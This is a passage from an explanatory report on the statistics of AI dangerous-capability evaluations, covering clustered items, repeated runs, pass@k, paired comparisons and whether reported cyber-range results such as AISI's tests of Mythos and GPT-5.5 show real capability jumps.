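RACE-H has about three questions per passage, much like the three per protocol in TroubleshootingBench, and clustering widens the RACE-H error bar by only 10%. TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions would give as much precision as about 130 independent ones if they were as weakly related as RACE-H questions, but only about 75 if they were as strongly related as DROP questions.

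Results from other tests vary even more. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, and the design effect was about 40. At a score of 75%, the 95% interval widened from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median ratio of 1.000 for Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots. Arena users rarely submit the same prompt twice, so there are hardly any clusters to correct for.

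No one appears to have published this ratio for a dangerous-capability suite. Nguyen and Fithian come closest, with a statistical model that includes differences in difficulty between METR's task families, but they don't report how much those differences widen the error bar on a score. A developer could calculate the ratio from its existing results, using only each item's score and cluster label. Until developers do, ρ = 0.5 for troubleshooting questions is only a plausible guess.

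A ratio measured once may not hold in every later use of the suite, because the correlation depends on the model. A model that performs about equally well on every protocol has a lower ρ than one that does well on some protocols and fails on others. The effective count also depends on what testers want to estimate. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows of data drawn from documents were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

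Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Readers can then see the smallest number of independent items that a suite might be equivalent to, even if ρ has not been measured.

### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error estimates how much results vary between clusters, so its reliability depends on the number of clusters, however many items they contain. It fails completely with only one cluster, because the deviations from the average cancel out and the formula gives a misleadingly small standard error. For a model that solves 20 of 40 items from a single source, the ordinary standard error is 8.0 percentage points and the clustered one is 1.3.

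With four equal clusters, as in a simplified Cybench, the clustered standard error formula underestimates the variance by about a quarter on average. The variance estimate is also very noisy because it uses only four cluster averages. Even if those averages follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval, extending 1.96 clustered standard errors either side of the estimated rate, would contain the true rate only about 81% of the time. With 50 clusters, it would contain the true rate about 94% of the time.

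Bowyer and colleagues tested the correction on simulated suites of the same four sizes as before, from 3 to 100 questions. They gave each simulated model an overall success rate, then gave each cluster its own rate, scattered around the overall rate. The amount of scatter depended on a number d, which they drew at random with an average of 1. In this set-up, ρ = 1/(1 + d), so ρ is 0.5 when d = 1.

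In the smaller suites, neither ordinary nor clustered normal intervals had the right coverage. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals didn't either, because they assume independent items. Only a Bayesian method that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at all four suite sizes.

That method starts with 10,000 random guesses, each a pair of values for the overall rate and d. It weights each guess by how well the guess predicts the number of successes in every cluster, draws a new sample in proportion to those weights, and takes the middle 95% of the overall rates in the new sample. Bowyer and colleagues provide a short script that does this in a fraction of a second. The method is a simple hierarchical model, which estimates a rate for each group and an overall rate together.

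As with independent items, the simulation favours the Bayesian method because the data follow the pattern it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues again tried other distributions of overall rates, and the Bayesian intervals still had close to the right coverage. These checks didn't vary the assumed distribution of d, so they give little evidence about suites whose items are much more strongly or weakly related than the method assumes. A suite with only four clusters has too little data to correct much for a wrong assumption about d. The Bayesian method is still the best of those they tested for a small clustered suite, and testers could rerun it with different assumptions about d to see how much the interval changes.

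Testers can use Wilson intervals as a rough alternative if they replace the number of items with the effective count. For 75 correct answers out of 150 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the interval is 39% to 61%, compared with 42% to 58% for independent items. Repeated runs of one item are also a cluster. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran 39 Cybench challenges three times each and averaged the runs for each challenge before averaging across challenges, so the 117 runs are not treated as 117 separate items.

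A score of zero needs separate treatment, because the clustered standard error is also zero and the results give no information about ρ. Kaur's calculations about clean results also require approximately independent trials. Testers can avoid estimating ρ by counting each cluster as a single item. A model can't fail a whole cluster without failing its first item, so the chance of failing the whole cluster is at most 1 − p. The zero-score formula therefore gives a valid upper bound with the number of clusters in place of n, provided that the clusters are independent and equal in size. If a model fails all 150 questions on 50 protocols, the upper bound on its true success rate is 5.8% with 95% confidence, whereas treating the questions as independent would give 2.0%.

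## How much does a score change when the same model is tested again?

A model that solves 20 of 40 items in one test might solve 17 or 23 of the same items in the next. Testers can average out this variation by running each item many times. But repeated runs don't show how the model would do on 40 different items, so an error bar based only on variation between runs can be much too narrow for a claim about the model's capability.

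### Chance in the items and chance in the runs

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. Let x be the model's chance of solving a particular item in one run. It may be 90% for one item and 5% for another, so the score depends partly on which items the suite's developers included. Var(x), the variance of x across the item universe, measures this source of chance. The other source is luck within runs. On an item with success chance x, each result is 1 or 0 and has variance x(1 − x). With n independent items and K runs of each, the variance of the score is

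[Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K] / n,

where E[x(1 − x)] is the average of x(1 − x) over the item universe. More items shrink both parts, but more runs shrink only the second. With one run per item, the two parts add up to p(1 − p), so the earlier formula for a single run already covers both.

In Miller's example, difficulty is evenly spread, which means that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of x is then 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3. Var(x) is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and E[x(1 − x)] is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. For a suite of 40 such items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

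| Runs per item | From runs alone | Full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

Running each item ten times reduces the run-to-run part of the standard error from 6.5 points to 2.0, but the full standard error falls only from 7.9 to 5.0. Another 90 runs per item would reduce it by only 0.4 points.

Repeated runs can help more or less than this, depending on how difficulty varies across items. If the model had a 50% chance on every item, ten runs per item would lower the full standard error to 2.5 points. If it always solved half the items and never solved the other half, every run would give the same results, and the standard error would stay at 7.9 points regardless of the number of runs.

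Repeated runs of the same item form a cluster, so testers shouldn't treat all the attempts as independent. If they did, ten runs of 40 items would count as 400 results, and at a score of 50% the standard error would be 2.5 points, when the correct figure is 5 points if item difficulty is evenly spread. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the 40 item averages instead.

For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to the right answer as the item's score. This removes run-to-run variation, as averaging over infinitely many runs would. It doesn't work for hacking tasks or for models that reason before they answer.

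### How much of the variation comes from runs

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of the variance that comes from differences between items rather than between runs of the same item. This share is called the *intraclass correlation*. It is the same quantity as ρ in the formula for related items, with each item as a cluster and its runs as the members. It equals 1/3 when the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

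GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, each attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, 64 times. The correlation between runs on the same question ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o on the hardest level, to 0.774, for GPT-5 on the easiest. So chance differences between runs accounted for between 23% and 70% of the variance in single results. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine information from several documents, the correlation for eight set-ups ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. GPT-5 with search had the highest score of the eight and the lowest correlation, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more consistent.

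Repeated runs reduce the standard error less when results on the same item are more strongly correlated between runs. For a suite of 40 items and a score of 50%, ten runs per item would reduce the standard error from 7.9 points to 4.8 if the correlation were 0.304, but only to 7.1 if it were 0.774.

A score can remain very uncertain even after many repeated attempts. GAIA's hardest level has only 26 questions, and GPT-5's score of 44.2% over 1,664 attempts still had a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 60%. Pooling the attempts as if they were independent would have given an interval of about 42% to 47%. Mustahsan and colleagues include the pooled formula in their recommendations, but their published intervals match a calculation from question averages, which is the right method.

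Their results also suggest that running each question only a few times can make a model look more consistent than it is. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimated correlation was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. One reason is that an average of two runs still depends heavily on chance, which makes the questions appear to differ more in difficulty than they do.

Some run-to-run variation comes from outside the model. Mustahsan and colleagues counted a run as wrong if it took longer than 120 seconds or hit an error it couldn't recover from, and they used another language model to mark the answers. Slow servers and inconsistent marking can therefore change a score.

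### Sixty thousand attempts at coding tasks

Hacking tasks are more like software tasks than trivia questions, because the model has to issue many commands and respond to the output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much scores vary between runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a suite of 500 software tasks. In each task, the model has to fix a reported problem in a software project, and automated tests check the fix.

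The study tested three models, each with two sets of tools and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. It ran the whole suite ten times with each of these 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation of single-run scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is more useful for planning other tests, because the gap between the highest and lowest score tends to grow with the number of runs.

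All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so these figures include only chance within runs. That kind of chance shrinks with the square root of the number of items, as the full standard error does. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 items therefore corresponds to

1.5 × √(500/40) = 5.3 points

on 40 items. The lowest and highest values would correspond to 2.5 and 6.4 points. This assumes that the 40 items have a similar mix of difficulty for the model and that luck on one item is independent of luck on another. On a suite where the model almost always fails, run-to-run variation would be smaller.

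Roughly half the variance in DeepSWE-preview's score in these results came from differences between runs, and half from the choice of items. The model averaged 34.4% with one set of tools, and its single-run scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. At that average, the standard error for one run of 500 independent items, counting both sources, is 2.1 points, and 1.5² is about half of 2.1². This split is within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues found on different tests.

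Scores can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, where a model always chooses the most probable token, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which token is most probable. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores at temperature 0 with the other set of tools ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that using temperature 0 never reduced the variation and sometimes increased it.

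Small differences can change the outcome because everything a model writes depends on what it has already written. In one task at temperature 0, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then wrote that it would search for a particular piece of code. It searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second run, it wrote that it would check the source code, then searched a whole directory and solved the task.

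Lowering the temperature can also make a model seem less capable. With the second set of tools, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. A tester who chose 0 to get a steadier score on a dangerous-capability test could underestimate the hazard.

Miller also objects to setting the temperature to 0 on statistical grounds. Suppose that a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model would always answer a question correctly if that probability was above 0.5 and never if it was below. This removes the randomness within runs, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With 40 questions, the standard error would be 7.9 percentage points, and repeated runs could no longer reduce it.

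### Luck in the choice of set-up

Testers often try several prompts, tools or time limits to find out what a model can do. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied how much these choices matter compared with chance. They built four science tasks in which an agent must find a published specialist model and run it correctly, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. On each task, they ran 432 configurations five times each. The configurations differed in the language model, the information the agent received, how it reasoned, how much time it had, and how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work.

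Across the three tasks where the specialist was better than the language model alone, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration, counting only runs that made a genuine attempt. Among all completed runs, the share was about 61%.

The 54% can't be compared directly with an intraclass correlation for items, because the rest of the variance comes from differences between configurations. It is more relevant to how testers choose a configuration. If they try many once each and keep the one with the highest score, they are partly selecting for luck, and its score will probably fall when they run it again. Chance can also affect whether an agent finishes. On a task about folding RNA, 72% of configurations finished within the time limit in some of their five runs but not in others.

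### What repeated runs show in cyber tests

There is less published data on repeated runs for hazardous skills, and it usually consists of averages. In its March 2026 card, OpenAI reports a pass@1 of 86.27% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on CVE-Bench, which is 88 successes in 102 attempts (three runs of each of 34 items). The average doesn't show how often the three runs of an item agreed. The standard error would be 3.4 points if all the items were equally hard, and 5.9 points, the same as for a single run, if the three runs always agreed. Assuming the items are independent, the true figure is between these two, and OpenAI could calculate it from the results for each item.

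A model with a low average success rate can still solve some scenarios occasionally. In the same card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking had an average success rate of 11% in Irregular's tests on CyScenarioBench but solved 5 of the 11 scenarios at least once. If that average weights every scenario equally, the model succeeded in about 24% of its attempts at those five.

### One attempt or many

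Pass@1 describes a typical attempt, but pass@k can matter more for a dangerous capability, because an attacker who fails to break into a system can often try again and usually knows when an attempt has worked. A model that succeeds in one run out of 20 is unreliable, but an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts with it has a 64% chance of at least one success.

Retries are less useful when they are risky or when the user can't tell which attempt succeeded. OpenAI chose pass@1 for CVE-Bench partly because defenders may notice large numbers of attempts. A novice given ten explanations for a failed biology experiment may not know which is right without testing them in the laboratory. Pass@1 is therefore a better measure of how much a model would help a novice with wet-lab troubleshooting, and OpenAI uses it for its open-ended troubleshooting questions.

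Bjarnason and colleagues recommend also reporting the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts at a task, which measures consistency. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a typical attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times.

Testers can't calculate pass@k for a suite from its average pass@1. Putting the average of 34.4% into the formula for a single item, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would give 88% for five attempts. The actual figure is only 52.9% because the model almost never solves some tasks, and retries hardly help on those. Testers have to estimate pass@k for each item and then average the results.

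If a model succeeds in c of m runs of an item, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in 16 runs, 455 of the 1,820 possible sets of 12 miss it, so pass@12 is 75%. That single success adds about 0.2 points to the pass@1 score of a 40-item suite but 1.9 points to its pass@12 score.

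OpenAI records pass@12 for its capture-the-flag challenges "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is a run). It is unclear from this wording whether OpenAI uses the formula. If it instead picks the 12 most successful runs, a challenge solved once in 16 runs would score 100%.

When a model rarely succeeds at a task, luck can decide whether it passes a test that requires only one success. A model passes a scenario in OpenAI's cyber range if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials. If its true chance of success were 5% per trial, it would pass the scenario in 56% of tests. Each of the 15 scenarios is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a few scenarios like this could change the same model's overall pass rate considerably from one test to the next.

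A model that fails every trial in a test might still succeed if given more attempts. In April 2025, OpenAI tested whether its o3 and o4-mini models could attack a simulated online retailer, with 30 trials in each test condition. Neither model completed the attack without partial solution code. When one model fails all 30 trials in one condition, its success rate on that scenario is below 9.5% with 95% confidence. But a model with a 9.5% success rate would succeed at least once in twelve attempts 70% of the time. Thirty failures are good evidence that a single attempt would fail, but only weak evidence about whether an attacker who kept trying would fail too.

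### Should the interval cover this test or all similar items?

The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 from a bootstrap that resamples the attempts at each item but not the items themselves.

OpenAI cautions that the method can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets because it leaves out variation between problems. It can also give intervals that are too tight if the model almost always or almost never solves a problem and there are few attempts. OpenAI used the same method and gave a similar caveat in its card for o3 and o4-mini. It did not describe an interval method in its March 2026 card, so it may have changed its practice.

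Resampling each item's attempts gives an interval that is too narrow when there are few runs per item, as in many dangerous-capability suites. With one run per item, every resample gives the same result, so the interval has zero width. With three runs per item, the method underestimates the run-to-run standard error by about 18% on average. Even with 16 runs, a model that solves an item 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing every run, and the item then adds nothing to the width of the interval.

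Ignoring the uncertainty from the choice of items is usually the larger problem. For the earlier suite of 40 items with evenly spread difficulty and ten runs each, an interval based on the runs alone extends about 4 points either side of the score, while one that also accounts for the choice of items extends about 10. The narrower interval would contain the true rate for the item universe only about 58% of the time. With 100 runs per item, this would fall to about 22%, because more runs narrow the interval but hardly improve the estimate.

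The narrower interval is for estimating how the model would score on average if testers ran these same 40 items many times. NIST calls this average *benchmark accuracy* and distinguishes it from *generalized accuracy*, the model's success rate on the wider population of similar items. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when another laboratory tries to reproduce a score, or when an engineer wants to know whether a broken server changed it. It can also be right when a particular item matters in itself, such as one based on a flaw in software that many hospitals use.

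However, danger thresholds concern capability, and attackers will mostly face targets that aren't in the suite, so the interval for a capability claim should cover generalized accuracy. Miller takes this view, as do Mustahsan and colleagues. Bjarnason and colleagues measure variation on a fixed set of tasks, which suits their question of how misleading a single run can be.

The item part of the standard error assumes that items are drawn at random, which nobody does for hazard items. OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges are public ones that met a list of criteria, and its staff designed the online retailer for the purpose. There is no list of all possible hacking tasks to sample from. If developers deliberately cover many kinds of target, their suite may be more representative than a random sample, and the real error smaller than the formula suggests. But if they all overlook the same kind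 of target, the real error could be much larger.

This is a good reason not to read the wider interval as a range for success against real targets. It doesn't justify using the narrower one for claims about capability, because that would assume the choice of items adds no error, which is even less plausible than assuming the items were sampled randomly. If the item universe consists of the items that the same developers might have produced under the same rules, the wider interval shows roughly how much the score could have changed if they had written or selected 40 others. Testers can report both intervals as long as they label them. In the example, they would report 50% ± 4 points for these 40 items and 50% ± 10 points for items like them.

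## When does a rise between two models show a real jump in capability?

Suppose a developer's last model solved 16 of the 40 items in a cyber suite and its new model solves 22, raising the score from 40% to 55%. Both scores have error bars, and the error bar on the difference can be wider than either of them. Whether the rise is good evidence of a real jump in capability depends on the number of items, the number of runs, and whether testers compare the models item by item or only by their totals.

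### Comparing totals and comparing items

Testers who know only the two totals have to make an *unpaired* comparison. It treats the scores as separate measurements, so their variances add up. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

In the example, the two scores have standard errors of 7.7 and 7.9 percentage points, and their difference has a standard error of 11.0 points. The 95% interval for the rise is 15 ± 22 points, so the new model could be slightly worse than the old one or far better.

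Checking whether the two scores' 95% confidence intervals overlap can miss a rise that the interval for their difference would detect. If both scores have the same standard error, the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds about 2.8 standard errors, but the separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 3.9.

In a *paired* comparison, testers subtract the old model's result from the new model's on every item, then calculate the standard error from the spread of these differences. If each model has one run per item, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. An unusually easy set of items raises both models' scores, and the subtraction removes most of that effect.

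The same two totals can therefore be strong or weak evidence of a real improvement. If the new model solves seven items that the old one failed and fails one that the old one solved, the standard error is 6.7 points and the interval is 15 ± 13. If it instead gains twelve items and loses six, the standard error is about 10.5 points and the interval is 15 ± 21, hardly narrower than the unpaired interval.

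The normal approximation is unreliable when the models disagree on so few items. An exact test treats each disagreement as a coin toss, because two equally good models should be equally likely to win each one. The first case has eight disagreements, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would happen 7% of the time. This figure is a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models are equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, so this difference is not quite significant, even though the normal interval excludes zero.

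Miller recommends pairing, or comparing two models item by item, where possible, because models tend to find the same items hard. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between their mean scores by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' chances of solving an item and n is the number of items. It can't remove the randomness in each model's answers to a given item, because the models don't share it. On a small suite with one run per item, that randomness may account for most of the noise.

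### The smallest rise a test can detect

Testers can work out before a test how large a rise it could reliably reveal. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that the test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a 95% interval to exclude zero, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences vary around the true one, and 20% of them fall more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. In Miller's formula for a paired comparison, this becomes

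δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n).

Here ω² is the variance, across items, of the gap between the two models' chances of success. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item.

In Miller's example, difficulty is evenly spread for both models, and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across items. Each model's chances then have a variance of 1/12, the covariance is 1/24, and

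ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.

Miller's figure of 1/9 does not follow from his assumptions, and it makes his recommended test size too large. Detecting a 3-point rise with no run-to-run variance takes 969 items by his figure and 727 by the corrected one. Including run-to-run variance has a much larger effect, raising the requirement to about 3,600 items with one run per item.

With ω² = 1/12 and σ² = 1/6 for each model, the minimum detectable effects in percentage points are:

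| Items | 1 run each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 57 | 34 | 30 | 26 |
| 20 | 40 | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| 40 | 29 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| 100 | 18 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 300 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A suite of 40 items with one run each can reliably detect only a rise of 29 points or more. Ten runs per item lower this threshold to 15 points, but unlimited runs lower it only to 13. The threshold also depends on how similar the models are. If their chances of success were uncorrelated, pairing would have no effect, and the threshold with one run per item would rise from 29 points to 31. Pairing matters more with ten runs per item, where the threshold would rise from 15 points to 20. The figures for ten-item suites are rough because the normal approximation is poor at that size.

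A test can still detect a smaller rise by luck, but the measured rise will then be too large. Suppose the true rise is 14 points and each model has one run on 40 items. The test would find a significant rise only about 29% of the time. The measured rise would have to be at least 20 points to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true rise by 40% or more.

The same arithmetic applies when testers report that two models perform about equally well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed comparably to the best closed models released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, of which only eight were expert-level. Under Miller's assumptions, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was about 13 points for the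 whole set and about 38 points for the expert tasks alone. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that GLM-5.2 is close to those models overall, but very little evidence about how they compare at the expert level.

### Three successes in ten, then six

Results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, are a well-known example of an apparent jump. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved later in its development. In May, it reported that this checkpoint had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and said that notable capability jumps don't always require a new model release.

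The second checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the first in three, a difference that *Fisher's exact test* shows could easily be luck. If someone divided the 20 results at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least three successes 37% of the time, so the p-value is 0.37. An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. The second checkpoint would have needed nine successes for the difference to be significant.

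This doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts each would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. Testers would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Even then, they would learn only which checkpoint is better on this particular network, because every attempt is a run of the same item.

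Other results make a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all 10 of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That difference alone has a p-value of 0.21. If the attempts are independent, a test that compares the checkpoints within each range and then combines the two comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.07.

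The evidence for a jump is also stronger when the comparison is with older models. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's April results, never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts with the same token budget. Comparing its zero completions with the earlier Mythos checkpoint's three gives a p-value of 0.21, while comparing them with the newer checkpoint's six gives 0.01. So there is good evidence that the newer Mythos checkpoint beats Opus 4.6 on this range, but not that it beats the earlier checkpoint.

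Reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same range also differ. OpenAI's system card, which describes AISI's tests before release, gives 1 success in 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives 2 of 10, citing AISI's announcement at the end of April. AISI's May post gives 3 of 10, which is its latest count and the right one to compare with the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10. The earlier count of 2 is comparable to Mythos Preview's count of 3 at the time of the April announcement.

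AISI's post doesn't explain why the count for GPT-5.5 changed. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* labels a curve in AISI's chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so AISI may have tested a different version, but nothing confirms this. Chance could also explain the change. If the same model had a 20% chance of finishing each attempt, it would succeed one, two or three times in ten attempts 77% of the time.

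### A gap of three points on expert tasks

AISI's narrow cyber tasks offer a comparison with more items. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tier and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. If the tier has 21 tasks, the gap is three successes out of 105 runs per model.

OpenAI's card helps show how wide that margin is. It reports AISI's pre-release results for GPT-5.5 on the same tier as 66.7% ± 15.9% for pass@1 and 90.5% ± 12.9% for pass@5. For GPT-5.4, the figures are 52.4% ± 19.2% and 71.4% ± 19.8%. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of interval these are, but both pass@5 intervals match the normal-approximation formula for a 95% interval with 21 tasks, using n − 1 in place of n. This match also confirms that the tier has 21 tasks, because 42 would give ± 9.0 and ± 13.8.

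If the two later scores have intervals about as wide as the one for GPT-5.5's pre-release pass@1, GPT-5.5's runs from about 56% to 87% and Mythos Preview's from 53% to 84%. In an unpaired comparison, the gap is 3 ± 22 points. Comparing the models task by task would narrow the margin to ± 16 points if their scores had a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, and to ± 7 if the correlation were 0.9. Even ± 7 is wider than the 3-point gap, so these results on the tier don't show which model is better.

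The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview reversed between two sets of published scores. GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% in the pre-release results and 71.4% in the later ones, while Mythos Preview scored 73% in AISI's first post and 68.6% later. Mythos Preview's lead of about six points became a lead of about three for GPT-5.5. Each model's own score changed by more than four points, which is larger than the later gap between them. The tasks or the model versions may have changed between reports, so these are not clean repeat tests.

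The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is larger, at 14.3 points in OpenAI's card, but still uncertain. The unpaired interval is ± 25 points, and the paired interval is ± 18 points if the correlation is 0.5. The paired interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were about 0.7 or higher. AISI can calculate the correlation from its results for each task, but readers can't calculate it from the averages alone.

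On pass@5, GPT-5.5 solved 19 of the 21 tasks at least once and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The evidence for an improvement is strongest if GPT-5.5 solved every task that GPT-5.4 did. In that case, the models disagreed on four tasks, all in GPT-5.5's favour. Two equally good models would split four disagreements that unevenly 12.5% of the time. Any other overlap would be weaker evidence, so the pass@5 results alone can't establish an improvement.

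### A rise that noise can't explain

FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of real software and hardware targets, gives a much clearer result. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges (38.1%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15.0%) on the same version. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 4.0 points, so the rise is 23 ± 8 points, almost six standard errors from zero.

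That conclusion holds even under unfavourable assumptions. Irregular doesn't report how many challenges both models solved. If there were none, the models would disagree on 120 challenges, 86 in Astra's favour and 34 in Sol's. Equally good models would produce a split that uneven only a few times in a million. Related challenges could make the calculated interval too narrow, but the variance would have to be about 8.5 times as large before the interval included zero. The 226 challenges would then provide only as much information as 26 or 27 independent ones.

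Scores also rose in three of the four tiers, from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, but seven is too few to rule out a substantial improvement in that tier.

Astra's lead was larger on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios, but it is weaker evidence than the 23-point rise on 226 challenges. The average success rate rose 32 points, from 27% to 59%, on only ten scenarios. Under Miller's assumptions, a rise of that size would be significant with ten runs of each scenario but not with one, and Irregular doesn't say how many runs it used.

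Even a statistically significant rise may not come from the model alone. Testers may have given the newer model more tokens, better tools or more chances to submit an answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Two of the benchmarks were AISI cyber tests: The Last Ones and a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges.

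McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raised cyber scores substantially, and that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. The size of a rise can therefore depend on the budget. At a small budget, both models may run out of tokens before they reach the hard part of a task, so the scores won't show a real improvement. If only the newer model gets a large budget, its score may rise even if it is no better. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. Readers should check whether budgets match, because AISI's April chart followed two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million tokens and Mythos Preview up to 100 million.

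Testers can also combine evidence from several suites into one estimate, which avoids picking out the luckiest result. If they compare a new model with an old one on ten independent suites, and the new model is no better, there is a 22% chance that at least one suite will show a significant rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared recent models with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

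This is better evidence of a jump than any count out of ten, because some of the benchmarks in the index are large. ExploitGym had 898 software flaws in the version that Epoch AI used. But the index counts each of AISI's four difficulty tiers as a benchmark, so its fifteen measurements aren't independent, and the results come from several organisations with different set-ups. Epoch also limits its claim to exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack. It found the evidence on discovering new flaws less clear, because spending on the search rose while the models improved.

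### How steady growth can look sudden

Even a real improvement may be less sudden than the scores suggest. The lowest possible score above zero on a suite of 40 items is 2.5%. A model with a true success rate of 1% will score zero 67% of the time and at least 2.5% otherwise.

Suppose that each new generation of a model has about three times the success rate of the last:

| True success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 40 items | Chance of scoring zero on 400 items |
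| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 89% | 30% |
| 1% | 67% | 2% |
| 3% | 30% | less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% | less than 0.1% |

Suppose the true success rate triples with each generation of models and reaches about 10% in the fourth. On a 40-item test, the first two generations would most likely score zero, the third might score 0%, 2.5% or 5%, the fourth would probably score around 10%, and a fifth would score around 30%. A chart of these results would show no ability for two or three generations and then a sudden rise, although the true rate had tripled every time. With 400 items, testers would almost certainly record at least one success from the second generation and would probably record one from the first.

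A score of zero is therefore weak evidence of which stage of this growth a model has reached. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. A score of 0 out of 40 is 67% likely if the true rate is 1% and 30% likely if it is 3%, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of only 2.3. Telling lower success rates apart takes far more data. In Kaur's own example, 520 prompts without a harmful output favour a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by a factor of 1.3.

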